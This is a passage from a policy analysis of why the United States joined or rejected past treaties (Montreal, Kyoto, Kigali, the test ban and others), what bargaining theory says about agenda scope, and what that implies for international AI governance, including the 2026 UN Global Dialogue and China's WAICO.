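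By 1986 DuPont and other American producers had made progress on substitutes for CFCs, and they supported international limits. Sunstein finds their reasons unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, the companies had reputations to protect, and they could expect to beat foreign rivals in the market for replacements. A wide agreement would also stop competitors from moving production to countries outside it. European officials suspected that the Americans had developed substitutes in secret. By contrast, when the Kyoto Protocol was agreed in 1997, nobody could sell a cheap replacement for coal, oil and gas, and American companies mostly fought the agreement.

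Developing countries got easy terms in the Montreal Protocol. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years before having to cut it, and richer countries later paid into a fund for them, initially $400 million. The protocol would have failed the test the Senate set in 1997, because poorer countries did not face limits in the same period. Senators accepted this when those countries used few CFCs. By 1997, senators expected developing countries' greenhouse gas emissions to overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015. Equal treatment seems to matter most to the Senate when the duty is expensive and the exempt country is a serious competitor.

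Magraw (2008), who ran the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss. Kyoto had a single subject, but meeting its limits would have affected power stations, cars, farms and factories, each with its own lobby. An AI agreement with one subject could likewise apply to a dozen developers or to every hospital and bank that uses their models. Senators may learn more from the number of activities an agreement regulates than from the number of topics on its agenda.

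Lower costs might not have been enough to make Kyoto succeed either. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, agreed with Sunstein that a global tax or permit market would make cuts cheaper, but doubted that it would much change who benefits. In one projection that Sunstein uses, warming of 2.5°C costs India almost 5% of its income, but costs the two largest emitters, the United States and China, only 0.45% and 0.22%.

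An earlier climate agreement provides the clearest test of whether cost affected US support. In 1992 the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The convention covered the same subject as the Kyoto Protocol, but American negotiators had kept binding emission limits out of it. Five years later, the United States balked at Kyoto's binding limits.

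The convention also shows why opponents distrust modest first steps. Its members agreed in 1995 to negotiate binding limits for rich countries only, and the 1997 resolution cites that history as part of its objection. A senator who remembers this could reasonably suspect that a voluntary AI declaration would lead to something similar. Senate approval also did not make membership permanent, since Trump ordered a withdrawal from the convention in January 2026.

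### Three narrow weapons agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a single class of weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the main new burden was inspection. The chemical industry had helped design the inspections and lobbied for the treaty, partly because members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. Congress later allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

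The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is narrower still, since it bans only nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in October 1999. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one who answered "present". The treaty needed 67 votes, so it fell 19 short.

The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and planned to continue its moratorium, so the immediate burden of complying can't explain why the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999) describes two main objections. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that confidence in American warheads would decline without tests, and that the research programme meant to replace testing would not be fully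 working for ten years. He particularly disliked the ban being permanent. Other critics thought that Russia could hide small explosions. Supporters pointed to a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and argued that any test too small to detect would not matter militarily.

Bad luck or bad management of the procedure also hurt the treaty. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. The Republican leader then offered a quick vote, knowing he could defeat the treaty, and the Democrats accepted. Senators scheduled 18 hours of debate, compared with 18 days for an earlier treaty on missile defences. On the eve of the vote, 62 senators signed a letter saying they would rather wait. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, so party loyalty probably lost it votes that a slower process might have won.

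The third agreement was a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Negotiators spent six years on a system of declarations and visits. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not support the draft. He argued that it would not catch countries that cheated and would put the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and companies at risk. Much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and inspectors can learn little about how a fermenter was last used once it has been cleaned. The treaty was never finished, so the Senate never voted on it. The United States already accepted the ban and rejected only the proposed way of checking compliance.

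### Kigali, where nearly everything was already law

Many of the substitutes that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In Kigali in 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down. This broadened the ozone treaty's agenda to include climate, and the United States still joined the agreement.

The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds majority it needed. All 27 opponents were Republicans, but 21 Republicans voted in favour. Capito (2022), a Republican supporter, argues in *Treaty Document No. 117-1* that ratification gave the EPA no new power, because Congress had already ordered an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036 on a schedule nearly identical to the amendment's. Trump had signed that law in 2020.

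Businesses supported the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs. NRDC's *Senate Ratifies Amendment to Global Treaty Phasing-Down Super-pollutant HFCs* notes that the US Chamber of Commerce backed it. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* reports an industry forecast of 33,000 additional manufacturing jobs and $5 billion more in exports by 2027. In his office's *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, presented the vote as a defence of American innovation against China. Weeks earlier, the Senate had split 50 to 50 over a much larger climate law. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* attributes the difference to the expected effects on business, since Kigali did not cover fossil fuels.

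Even under helpful conditions, an agreement still needed a willing president. The Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022) reports that a group of Republicans asked Trump to send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate and that he never did.

Just before the final vote, senators added a declaration that China is not a developing country, and told the secretary of state to propose removing China from the protocol's list of such countries. This passed 96 to 0, even though senators disagreed about refrigerants.

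### What separates the cases

| Agreement | US decision | New burden on the US | Could the US check on others? | Duties of rivals | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Joined 1988, 83–0 | Small beside the benefits | Mostly | Later for developing countries | In favour by 1986 |
| Climate convention | Joined 1992 | Almost none | Mostly through their own reports | Lighter for developing countries | Little at stake |
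| Chemical Weapons Convention | Joined 1997, 74–26 | Mainly inspections | Largely | The same | In favour |
| Kyoto Protocol | Never ratified; 95–0 for conditions it did not meet | Large | Fairly well, from fuel statistics | None for developing countries | Mostly against |
| Nuclear test ban | Rejected 1999, 48–51 | None at first, disputed later | Disputed for small tests | The same | Little at stake |
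| Biological weapons protocol | Refused 2001, no vote | Risk to secrets | Not in Washington's view | The same | Drug companies wary |
| Kigali Amendment | Joined 2022, 69–27 | Almost none | Mostly | Later for China | In favour |

Scope is the least useful factor for distinguishing the agreements the United States joined from those it did not. All seven had one main subject, but the United States joined only four, so a narrow subject was not enough to secure its membership. None combined several unrelated subjects, so these cases can't show whether a broader scope would have made the United States less likely to join.

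Reciprocity also doesn't explain well which agreements the United States joined. The country rejected the test ban and the biological weapons protocol, which had the same rules for every member, but joined Montreal and Kigali, which gave developing countries more time to comply. Industry's position fits the environmental agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention but explains little about the test ban. Verification helps explain the weapons agreements but not Kyoto, since a country's fuel use gives a fair estimate of its carbon emissions.

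How large a burden an agreement seemed to place on the United States, in money or security risk, best explains whether it joined. But counting security risks weakens this explanation, because almost any objection can then be described as a burden after the fact. A more useful sign, visible beforehand, is whether the United States had already accepted the main burden at home. It had banned most CFC sprays before joining the Montreal Protocol, ordered the destruction of chemical weapons before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and passed its HFC law before joining the Kigali Amendment. The nuclear test ban fits this pattern less well, because the United States had already stopped testing, but many senators were unwilling to make that permanent when they doubted that a Russian violation could be detected.

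Seven famous cases are a small sample, and the explanations overlap, as when DuPont's substitutes won over industry by reducing the cost. Still, the pattern suggests that anyone who wants the United States to sign a binding AI agreement should first look at what Congress has enacted. So far, Congress has enacted nothing comparable for frontier AI.

### How AI differs

DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements, but an AI developer that stops at a certain level of capability gives up the product its future depends on. Nobody sells a substitute that is equally capable and known to be safe. Developers can accept a requirement for testing and security more easily than a limit on capability, because they can still sell the model. If safer methods turned out to be cheap, or customers began to insist on them, the leading companies might come to want a global rule, as DuPont did.

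The benefits of an AI agreement are also harder to estimate. By 1987 scientists had found an ozone hole over Antarctica the size of the United States, and officials could estimate how many cases of skin cancer ozone loss would cause. No comparable figure exists for loss of control over AI, and experts disagree about whether it will happen. Officials who support an agreement therefore have to argue from a danger that is still mostly hypothetical, against opponents who can estimate the lost revenue.

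Probably the most serious difference between AI and the subjects of earlier agreements is that compliance is harder to check. Nuclear explosions shake the ground and chemical stockpiles take up space, but a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and keep anywhere. The data centres that train the largest models are conspicuous, but from outside a forbidden training run looks much like ordinary commercial work. In this respect AI most resembles biology, where the United States rejected a draft agreement because it thought the inspections would not catch cheats and would put American secrets at risk. Any proposal for foreign inspectors in American data centres would face the same two objections.

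China's place in AI also rules out the simplest bargain from the Montreal Protocol, which gave countries that used few CFCs extra time to comply. The United States could accept that, but the 96 to 0 vote suggests that no Senate would give China extra time on AI.

Finally, AI changes faster than treaties do. If an AI agreement had taken as long as Kigali to get through the Senate, senators today would be voting on a text written before ChatGPT was released. The Montreal Protocol's members solved a milder version of this problem by allowing themselves to tighten limits on chemicals already in the protocol without new ratification. In 1990 they turned the planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. A similar clause would keep an AI agreement current, but it would also give an international body some authority over American AI policy, which is what the Trump administration has most firmly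 ruled out.

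## Does narrowing an agenda make agreement more likely in theory?

It is unclear from the earlier agreements how a longer agenda affects American support. Economists and political scientists have studied this using theories of bargaining, in which a government joins an agreement if it expects to be better off inside it than outside. These theories give good reasons both to narrow an agenda and to widen it. Which reasons matter more depends on who gains and who loses from each subject.

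### Fewer subjects, fewer objections

Every extra subject takes time to negotiate and may give somebody a reason to refuse. Koremenos and colleagues list three drawbacks of a wider scope. Bargaining takes more effort. A government that likes the deal as a whole can hold it up until the others concede something extra. Failure on one subject can also spread to the rest. For example, a dispute over chip exports could close an incident channel that both sides still want.

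Even small risks of objection can add up quickly as an agenda grows. Suppose each chapter of a text has an independent 5% chance of containing something Washington can't accept. The chance that at least one chapter does is about 40% for a text with ten chapters and about 10% for a text with two. But this calculation assumes that Washington would reject the whole text over any one chapter, and a government may accept a chapter it dislikes to get one it wants.

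Governments are also divided. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader who bargains simultaneously with foreign counterparts and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. The leader's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would get the necessary approval at home. A deal is possible only if the win-sets of all the parties overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Approval can be any decision needed to carry out the deal, not just a vote, so the idea also covers a voluntary text that works only if American companies follow it.

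By this account the American win-set is small, because a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate and most Americans, living in a relatively self-sufficient country, lose little when talks fail. Publicity can shrink the win-set further by drawing in people who don't much mind if talks fail, which Putnam thinks happened with the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s. A longer agenda could have a similar effect, since adding labour and copyright to a text on AI safety would give unions, publishers and film studios a reason to get involved.

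The group with the most at stake in a subject tends to hold the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each group sets its country's position on the subject it cares most about, other countries will almost certainly find the resulting package unacceptable.

A small win-set can be an advantage in bargaining. Jimmy Carter's secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that the canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, which made it harder for the Panamanians to ask for more. American complaints about a long AI agenda may be partly a similar tactic. Foreign governments that drop a subject at the first objection could concede more than Washington needs.

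The opposite danger is that a president promises something Congress won't deliver. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. A short agenda reduces this risk if it leaves out promises that need new laws.

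### Starting with the willing

A smaller membership might make an agreement deeper. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that institutions that start small and admit others later tend to end up deeper than those that start with many members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states, ranked from least to most by how much pollution each wants to emit. If all eleven vote on a common limit, the sixth state's preferred level wins, because half the others want less pollution and half want more. If only the five cleanest states join, the stricter level preferred by the third state wins. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept strict limits.

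For AI, this would mean a few governments that favor regulation writing the rules and waiting for the United States to join. A group of willing states can agree to deeper commitments because it leaves out the reluctant ones, but that helps little if the United States is left out, because most of the companies the rules are for are based there.

Gilligan disputes that broader agreements have to be weaker. By "broader" he means having more members, not covering more subjects, and he argues that adding members weakens an agreement only if everyone has to adopt the same policy. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols, for example, set different limits for different countries. If a reluctant state can have a looser limit, more willing states don't need to relax theirs.

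In his model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member and offers the others just enough to make them sign and comply. In his five-state example, four states emit 1 unit of pollution each without a treaty and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5. If the fifth state also joins, it cuts its pollution only to 1.34, but the total falls to about 2.2. Three of the original four cut further, from 0.33 to 0.11 each, because they get something in return from the fifth. The proposer pollutes slightly more than under the four-state treaty.

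This result depends on the strong assumption, which Gilligan acknowledges, that nobody gets a treaty that round if any invited state refuses. The fifth state would be better off staying out while the other four cut. It joins only because its refusal would stop them from cutting. The United States is under no such pressure over AI declarations, since other governments have signed them without it.

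It can also be hard to win support for unequal duties, as the Senate's unanimous vote on China's status in the Kigali debate suggests. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single deal for all states wastes incentives, because it makes the same offer to states with very different costs of complying, while tailoring a separate deal to each state multiplies the costs of negotiating.

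### Why agreements tend to be small or shallow

The temptation to stay out and let others do the work is central to Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. No higher authority can enforce a treaty between states, so it has to be one that its members want to stay in. Let S(k) be what a state gets as one of k members, and N(k) what it gets as an outsider when there are k members. The membership is stable if:

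S(k) ≥ N(k − 1) and N(k) ≥ S(k + 1)

The left-hand condition means that no member would gain by leaving. The right-hand one means that no outsider would gain by joining.

An invented example shows why large agreements have trouble meeting the left-hand condition. Suppose a precaution costs the state that takes it 5 and is worth 2 to every state, including that one. Members take the precaution only if this benefits them as a group. Two members wouldn't take it, because each would pay 5 to receive 4. Three members would each receive 6 and come out 1 ahead. If one of them left, the other two would stop and the leaver would get nothing, so all three stay. But a fourth state would not join, because it gains 6 by staying out and would gain only 3 by joining, after paying its own cost. The agreement therefore stops at three members, even if a hundred states would benefit from a wider one.

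If the precaution is worth only 0.3 to each state, it takes 17 members to make it worthwhile. The stable agreement is therefore much larger, but each member gains only 0.1. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion with two more general models. When many countries share a problem, self-enforcing agreements can do little about it. They either attract few members or attract many because there is little to gain.

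So few countries build frontier AI that if the United States and China both restrained their developers, they would provide most of the benefit themselves, and two members might be enough. Barrett's result is therefore less discouraging for limits on frontier AI than for cuts in greenhouse gases. It is more discouraging about wide participation, because other governments would enjoy much of the added safety whether they joined or not. Anyone who wants them to take on burdensome duties has to offer them some other benefit.

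### Adding a subject to make a deal

Issue linkage means joining separate subjects in one deal so that each party gains on something. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argue for it using the economics of exchange. If one country cares more about safety and another more about development, each can concede on the subject it cares less about, and both end up better off.

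They contrast this with linkage as a use of power, in which a country that is strong in one area uses its strength to get its way in another. They thought this lay behind most of the well-known cases. Richard Nixon's administration, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. A government that has seen this done may suspect the same motive when someone proposes adding a subject to an AI text.

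Adding subjects can also backfire. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) analyses the "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding or removing a subject or a party can create such a zone or destroy an existing one. Advice to shorten or lengthen an agenda is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which subjects to remove or add.

Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that governments widen agendas when members are numerous and have different interests, when the benefits of a single subject would go mostly to a few states, and when the temptation to cheat is strong. Rich countries have often linked environmental rules to development and technology because they needed the cooperation of poorer countries that cared less about the environment. Linkage can also help enforce a deal. American politicians may want a tariff on European wine, for example,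 but they know that Europe could retaliate against American beef. Koremenos and colleagues expect governments to keep adding subjects until the drawbacks of the next one would roughly equal its benefits.

The first two of these circumstances apply to a worldwide AI agreement. It would have many members with different interests, and the United States and its allies would probably value a text on safety alone more than developing countries would. A deal between the United States and China would have only two members, but the temptation to cheat is strong there too, which may be one reason their AI talks have been part of a wider bargain over trade.

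Linkage can even let a leader adopt policies that would otherwise fail at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Putnam shows that each policy had supporters within its own government who could not have won without the summit. Some opponents of a policy will accept it in return for, say, more jobs in export industries, but those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, which only foreign governments can provide. Putnam calls this "synergistic linkage".

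For AI, a comparable deal might combine safety testing with foreign promises to protect American models from theft or to buy American technology, neither of which Congress can impose on other countries by law. This agenda would be longer than one limited to safety, but some senators might find the deal easier to support. However, the Bonn deal worked because a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for. The American security officials who want to test frontier models could be such a minority. It is harder to think of a similar group in the Trump administration that wants international rules for American companies.

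Short agendas can still allow some linkage. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) recommends splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Each negotiation then stays fairly simple, and governments can still trade concessions on one gas for concessions on another.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the United States, its allies and developing states could make an agreement on up to three subjects. The numbers below are invented and represent each party's benefits minus its costs, in arbitrary units.

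| Subject | United States | Allies | Developing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | +4 | +3 | −1 |
| Capacity-building | −3 | −1 | +5 |
| Rules on companies | −6 | +2 | +1 |

Developing states lose slightly from sharing safety information because reporting takes up scarce staff time and mostly concerns systems built elsewhere. The United States pays for much of the capacity-building, and the rules fall mostly on its companies. Each party joins if its total payoff is greater than zero, the payoff from staying out.

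| Package | United States | Allies | Developing states | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | +4 | +3 | −1 | Developing states |
| Safety and capacity-building | +1 | +2 | +4 | Nobody |
| Safety and rules on companies | −2 | +5 | 0 | United States; developing states have no reason to join |
| All three | −5 | +4 | +5 | United States |

Whether a narrower agenda makes agreement more likely depends more on which subjects negotiators drop than on how many. The United States refuses to join when the agenda covers safety, capacity-building and rules on companies. Dropping only the rules on companies brings it in and leaves safety with capacity-building, the only combination of these subjects that everyone joins. If negotiators drop only capacity-building, the United States still refuses and developing states lose their reason to join. If they drop both, the United States joins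 but developing states do not.

The United States, however, gets 4 from a safety deal with its allies alone and only 1 from the deal that everyone joins. It will choose the wider deal only if having developing states on board is worth more than 3 to it, for instance because it wants their incident reports or their business. A smaller capacity-building programme would make that choice easier. If the programme were a third of the size, with costs and benefits shrinking in proportion, the United States would get 3 from the wider deal and developing states would still gain about 0.7. Negotiators can therefore sometimes scale a subject back instead of dropping it.

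The result also depends on the numbers. If capacity-building costs the United States 5 instead of 3, its total for the two-subject deal is 4 − 5 = −1. It therefore refuses, and no combination of the three subjects gets everyone to agree. Yet the three parties' totals of −1, +2 and +4 still add up to 5, so the others gain more than enough to cover the American loss. If the allies took over 1.5 of the American cost, they and the United States would each end up with 0.5. The obstacle here is how the cost is divided, which a shorter agenda would not fix.

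Suppose the United States stays out of the three-subject deal, and sharing safety information is then worth nothing to the others because American companies hold the most important information. The allies get −1 from capacity-building and +2 from the rules, a total of +1. Developing states get +5 and +1, a total of +6. Both groups still join, so the agreement survives but loses its safety content. It might still look like a success if judged only by the number of signatures.

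Even that agreement could be fragile. The allies have only 1 to spare, so they would drop out if they had to cover half of the 3 that the United States would have paid for capacity-building. They would also benefit less from the rules on companies if American developers could ignore them.

The American loss from capacity-building may be the least certain number in the example. If capacity-building consists of the export packages that the American delegation promoted in New Delhi, the United States might gain from it, and would then have no reason to prefer an agenda without it. Developing states might gain less, because they would depend more on American suppliers.

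### What the example leaves out

Real negotiators don't have a table of everyone's gains. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries. Governments also have reason to mislead, since exaggerating their losses may get them better terms. If the United States says it would lose 5 from capacity-building, its allies can't easily tell whether the true figure is 3. With AI, governments may not even know their own gains and losses, because nobody can say how much a shared warning about a dangerous model will be worth.

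The example also assumes that nobody cheats, but a state could sign, collect its benefits and keep its worst incidents secret. Koremenos and colleagues expect membership to become more restrictive as cheating becomes more tempting and when governments are unsure of each other's intentions. A demanding entry requirement can then help show which governments mean to keep their word. An AI agreement that any government can sign without meeting such a requirement gives little information about this.

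A single number for the United States also doesn't show how gains and losses are divided among Americans. Putnam argues that a concession should be judged by how much it improves the odds of approval at home, not by its total value to the country. A deal worth +1 to Americans as a whole could fail if the losses fell on six companies with good access to the White House, and one worth −1 could pass if key senators supported it.

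Staying out may be worth less than zero to the United States, because American developers would bear some of the cost if other governments imposed rules on any company that sold AI in their markets. In the example, the United States would join the three-subject deal if staying out were worth less than −5 to it. The United States could also try to punish governments that adopted such rules, which would make the deal less valuable to them.

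Finally, an election can change what a deal is worth to the United States after everyone has signed. A deal that gives it only +1 could become a loss if the next president cares less about allies or more about the budget. The order in which parties keep their promises therefore matters. West Germany and Japan kept their side of the Bonn bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and he still kept his word. Developing states that shared incident data first and waited for American money would be taking the same risk, possibly with a different president by the time the money was due.

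## What does a narrow agenda cost in participation by other countries?

In that invented example, developing states refuse a deal on safety alone because it takes up their officials' time and gives them little in return. Real governments have stated their preferences in Geneva, New Delhi and Shanghai, and much of what they ask for is not about safety.

### What governments ask for

For many governments, getting people online is a more basic problem than the risks of frontier AI, and stricter tests of frontier models won't solve it. In July 2026 President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings leaders of countries such as Namibia, Nigeria and Togo together with technology executives. Tanner and colleagues report that its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

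Governments also want to be able to shape AI, not just use it. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. Their conclusions, in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, include the need to build "capacity, not access alone". For example, a hospital has access if its doctors can use an American chatbot, and it has capacity if local engineers can adapt the chatbot to patients' languages and someone in the health ministry can tell when it gives bad advice.

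Ethiopia's technology ministry gave similar reasons for joining a new Chinese-led AI organisation, citing a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation" (Xinhua, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*, 2026). India's slogan for its New Delhi summit was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, quotes the head of an AI auditing company who liked the slogan and thought no credible Western summit would have used it.

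The EU's statement in Geneva was closer to the safety agenda. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. That position suits the EU, which already has a strict AI law and doesn't want others to undercut it.

Rich countries want a say in decisions too. Perrigo found delegates in New Delhi worried about how much "middle powers" such as Canada, India and the European states depend on American technology, after Donald Trump threatened to take Greenland by force. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva meeting that it "gives every country a seat at the table" (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026).

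What governments ask for may differ from what their citizens need. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, said after the New Delhi summit that she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, although India's huge technology workforce may be unusually exposed. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, which they think hides the question of who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads.

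Most of these governments have few specialists who could act on the warnings they would get from a meeting confined to the severe risks of frontier AI. They also have little to offer in return, since they have no frontier developers whose incidents they could report. But they do have an interest in safety. Safeguards are often weaker outside English, so a safety programme that tested models in Amharic or Swahili would be useful to Ethiopia or Kenya.

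### The consultation before Geneva

The best evidence of what different groups want comes from the six months of consultation before the Global Dialogue. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes how the co-chairs held virtual and in-person sessions and invited written answers to a set of questions. In the more than 1,500 answers, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

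The co-chairs let respondents choose up to four themes from a fixed list, according to the question reproduced in the response from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The list included safety, capacity-building, human rights, human oversight, and the social and economic effects of AI, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. The ranking suggests that governments chose capacity-building most often, but it doesn't show how many would give up safety to get it, or would stay away from a meeting that left out capacity-building.

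The safety option was also very broad. Its full name was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and CFG, a European think tank, called it the umbrella over three other themes that CFG had selected, including human rights and human oversight. A charity worried about biased welfare software could choose the same option as a laboratory worried about engineered viruses, so the groups that put safety first were not necessarily asking for the narrow agenda that some reformers propose.

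This was also not a representative survey, since anyone with an interest could answer and many did not. Tanner and colleagues don't separate rich governments from poor ones in their account of the ranking. Civil society sent the most submissions, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. Many of the groups that put safety first were therefore probably African or Asian, although there is no published breakdown by both region and type of respondent. If so, the disagreement often described as rich countries wanting safety and poor countries wanting development is mostly between governments and everyone else.

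The submissions themselves give a better idea of what a broad agenda would mean in practice:

- GSA (2026), in a submission published by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, wanted the Dialogue to build on proposals for a Global Fund on AI and to track the money that governments provide.
- Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries share a duty but richer ones must do more.
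- CCIA (2026), a technology industry association based in Washington, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments".

The principle of differentiated responsibilities would be especially hard for Washington to accept. It was the basis for exempting developing countries from Kyoto's emission limits, an exemption the Senate had objected to in advance. A training fund would cost the United States some money, but this principle could give China lighter duties than the United States in any later agreement.

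Some supporters of wide membership also worried about a wide agenda. GPD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), written with groups from Latin America and Africa, warned that the Dialogue could become "another diffuse forum". GPD and its partners wanted governments, companies and civil society to talk to each other instead of reading out speeches.

### Who came and what they agreed

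According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, 163 of the 193 UN members sent delegations to Geneva. That is far more countries than attended any AI summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 people took part.

Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. This slightly overstates its distance, since it sent a White House adviser to speak, but a government that considered the meeting important would have sent someone more senior.

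The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term. The United States could have asked for a vote, as it did six months later over the membership of the scientific panel. Washington seems willing to tolerate a very broad discussion that imposes no duties, but seems to have little interest in taking part.

One of the four thematic sessions was on safety, but the co-chairs gave safety no heading of its own among the four areas of agreement they identified: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights with an emphasis on protecting children, and the need for cooperation. The co-chairs may have left safety out because governments agreed less about it, or because the other subjects took up more of their attention.

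The scientific panel's report, presented at the same meeting, gave safety much more weight. According to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. At a Brookings discussion later in July, several participants said the panel had taken the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the governments' debate abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

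### China's competing offer

Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is independent of the UN, although Guterres attended the ceremony.

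SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes three priorities for WAICO: training people and sharing technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI and development. A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. WAICO is open to any state, but it mentions safety mainly in its general aims.

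Eight more countries had joined by the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia. SESEC then listed 16 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Brazil sent its minister for management and innovation in public services to the signing. In November, Xinhua reported 38 founding members and said China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

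A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that the organisation's first 37 members contain nearly half of the world's people and territory. By ordinary population figures, the share of people is closer to 40%, and over two fifths of those people live in China. Most of the other members have limited technical capabilities, so the organisation will depend heavily on what China chooses to provide.

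President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to DW. He also warned of "new historical injustices" if developing countries were left behind. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports a more specific promise of 5,000 training places over five years. If China divided those places equally among the other 37 members, each could send about 27 people a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry in Lesotho, but hardly any to Indonesia's workforce.

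### Do narrow talks push countries towards Beijing?

Critics of a narrow, American-centred agenda say it leaves developing countries with no alternative to China. The membership of China's new organisation offers some support for this. Of the 37 countries that had joined by August, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the declaration at Bletchley, the meeting that started the safety summits. The other 33 had no part in that meeting, and China offered them a founding role in its organisation.

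The dates fit the claim less well. SESEC traces WAICO to an initiative on global AI governance that China launched in 2023. China released that initiative in October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, so its project was not a response to the summit. China proposed the organisation itself in July 2025, after the broad Paris summit. The founders signed up after an even broader summit in New Delhi and the first session of a UN forum open to everyone. If countries had turned to China for lack of broad agendas elsewhere, they should have had less reason to do so by then.

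Countries' relations with China and the United States explain many of their decisions better than the Bletchley agenda does. Cuba, Iran, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela would have had reasons to join a Chinese-led body whatever the Bletchley agenda was. India has pressed for development and access as hard as anyone, but it did not join WAICO, as Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports. It is a rival of China and prefers to lead its own agenda. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards.

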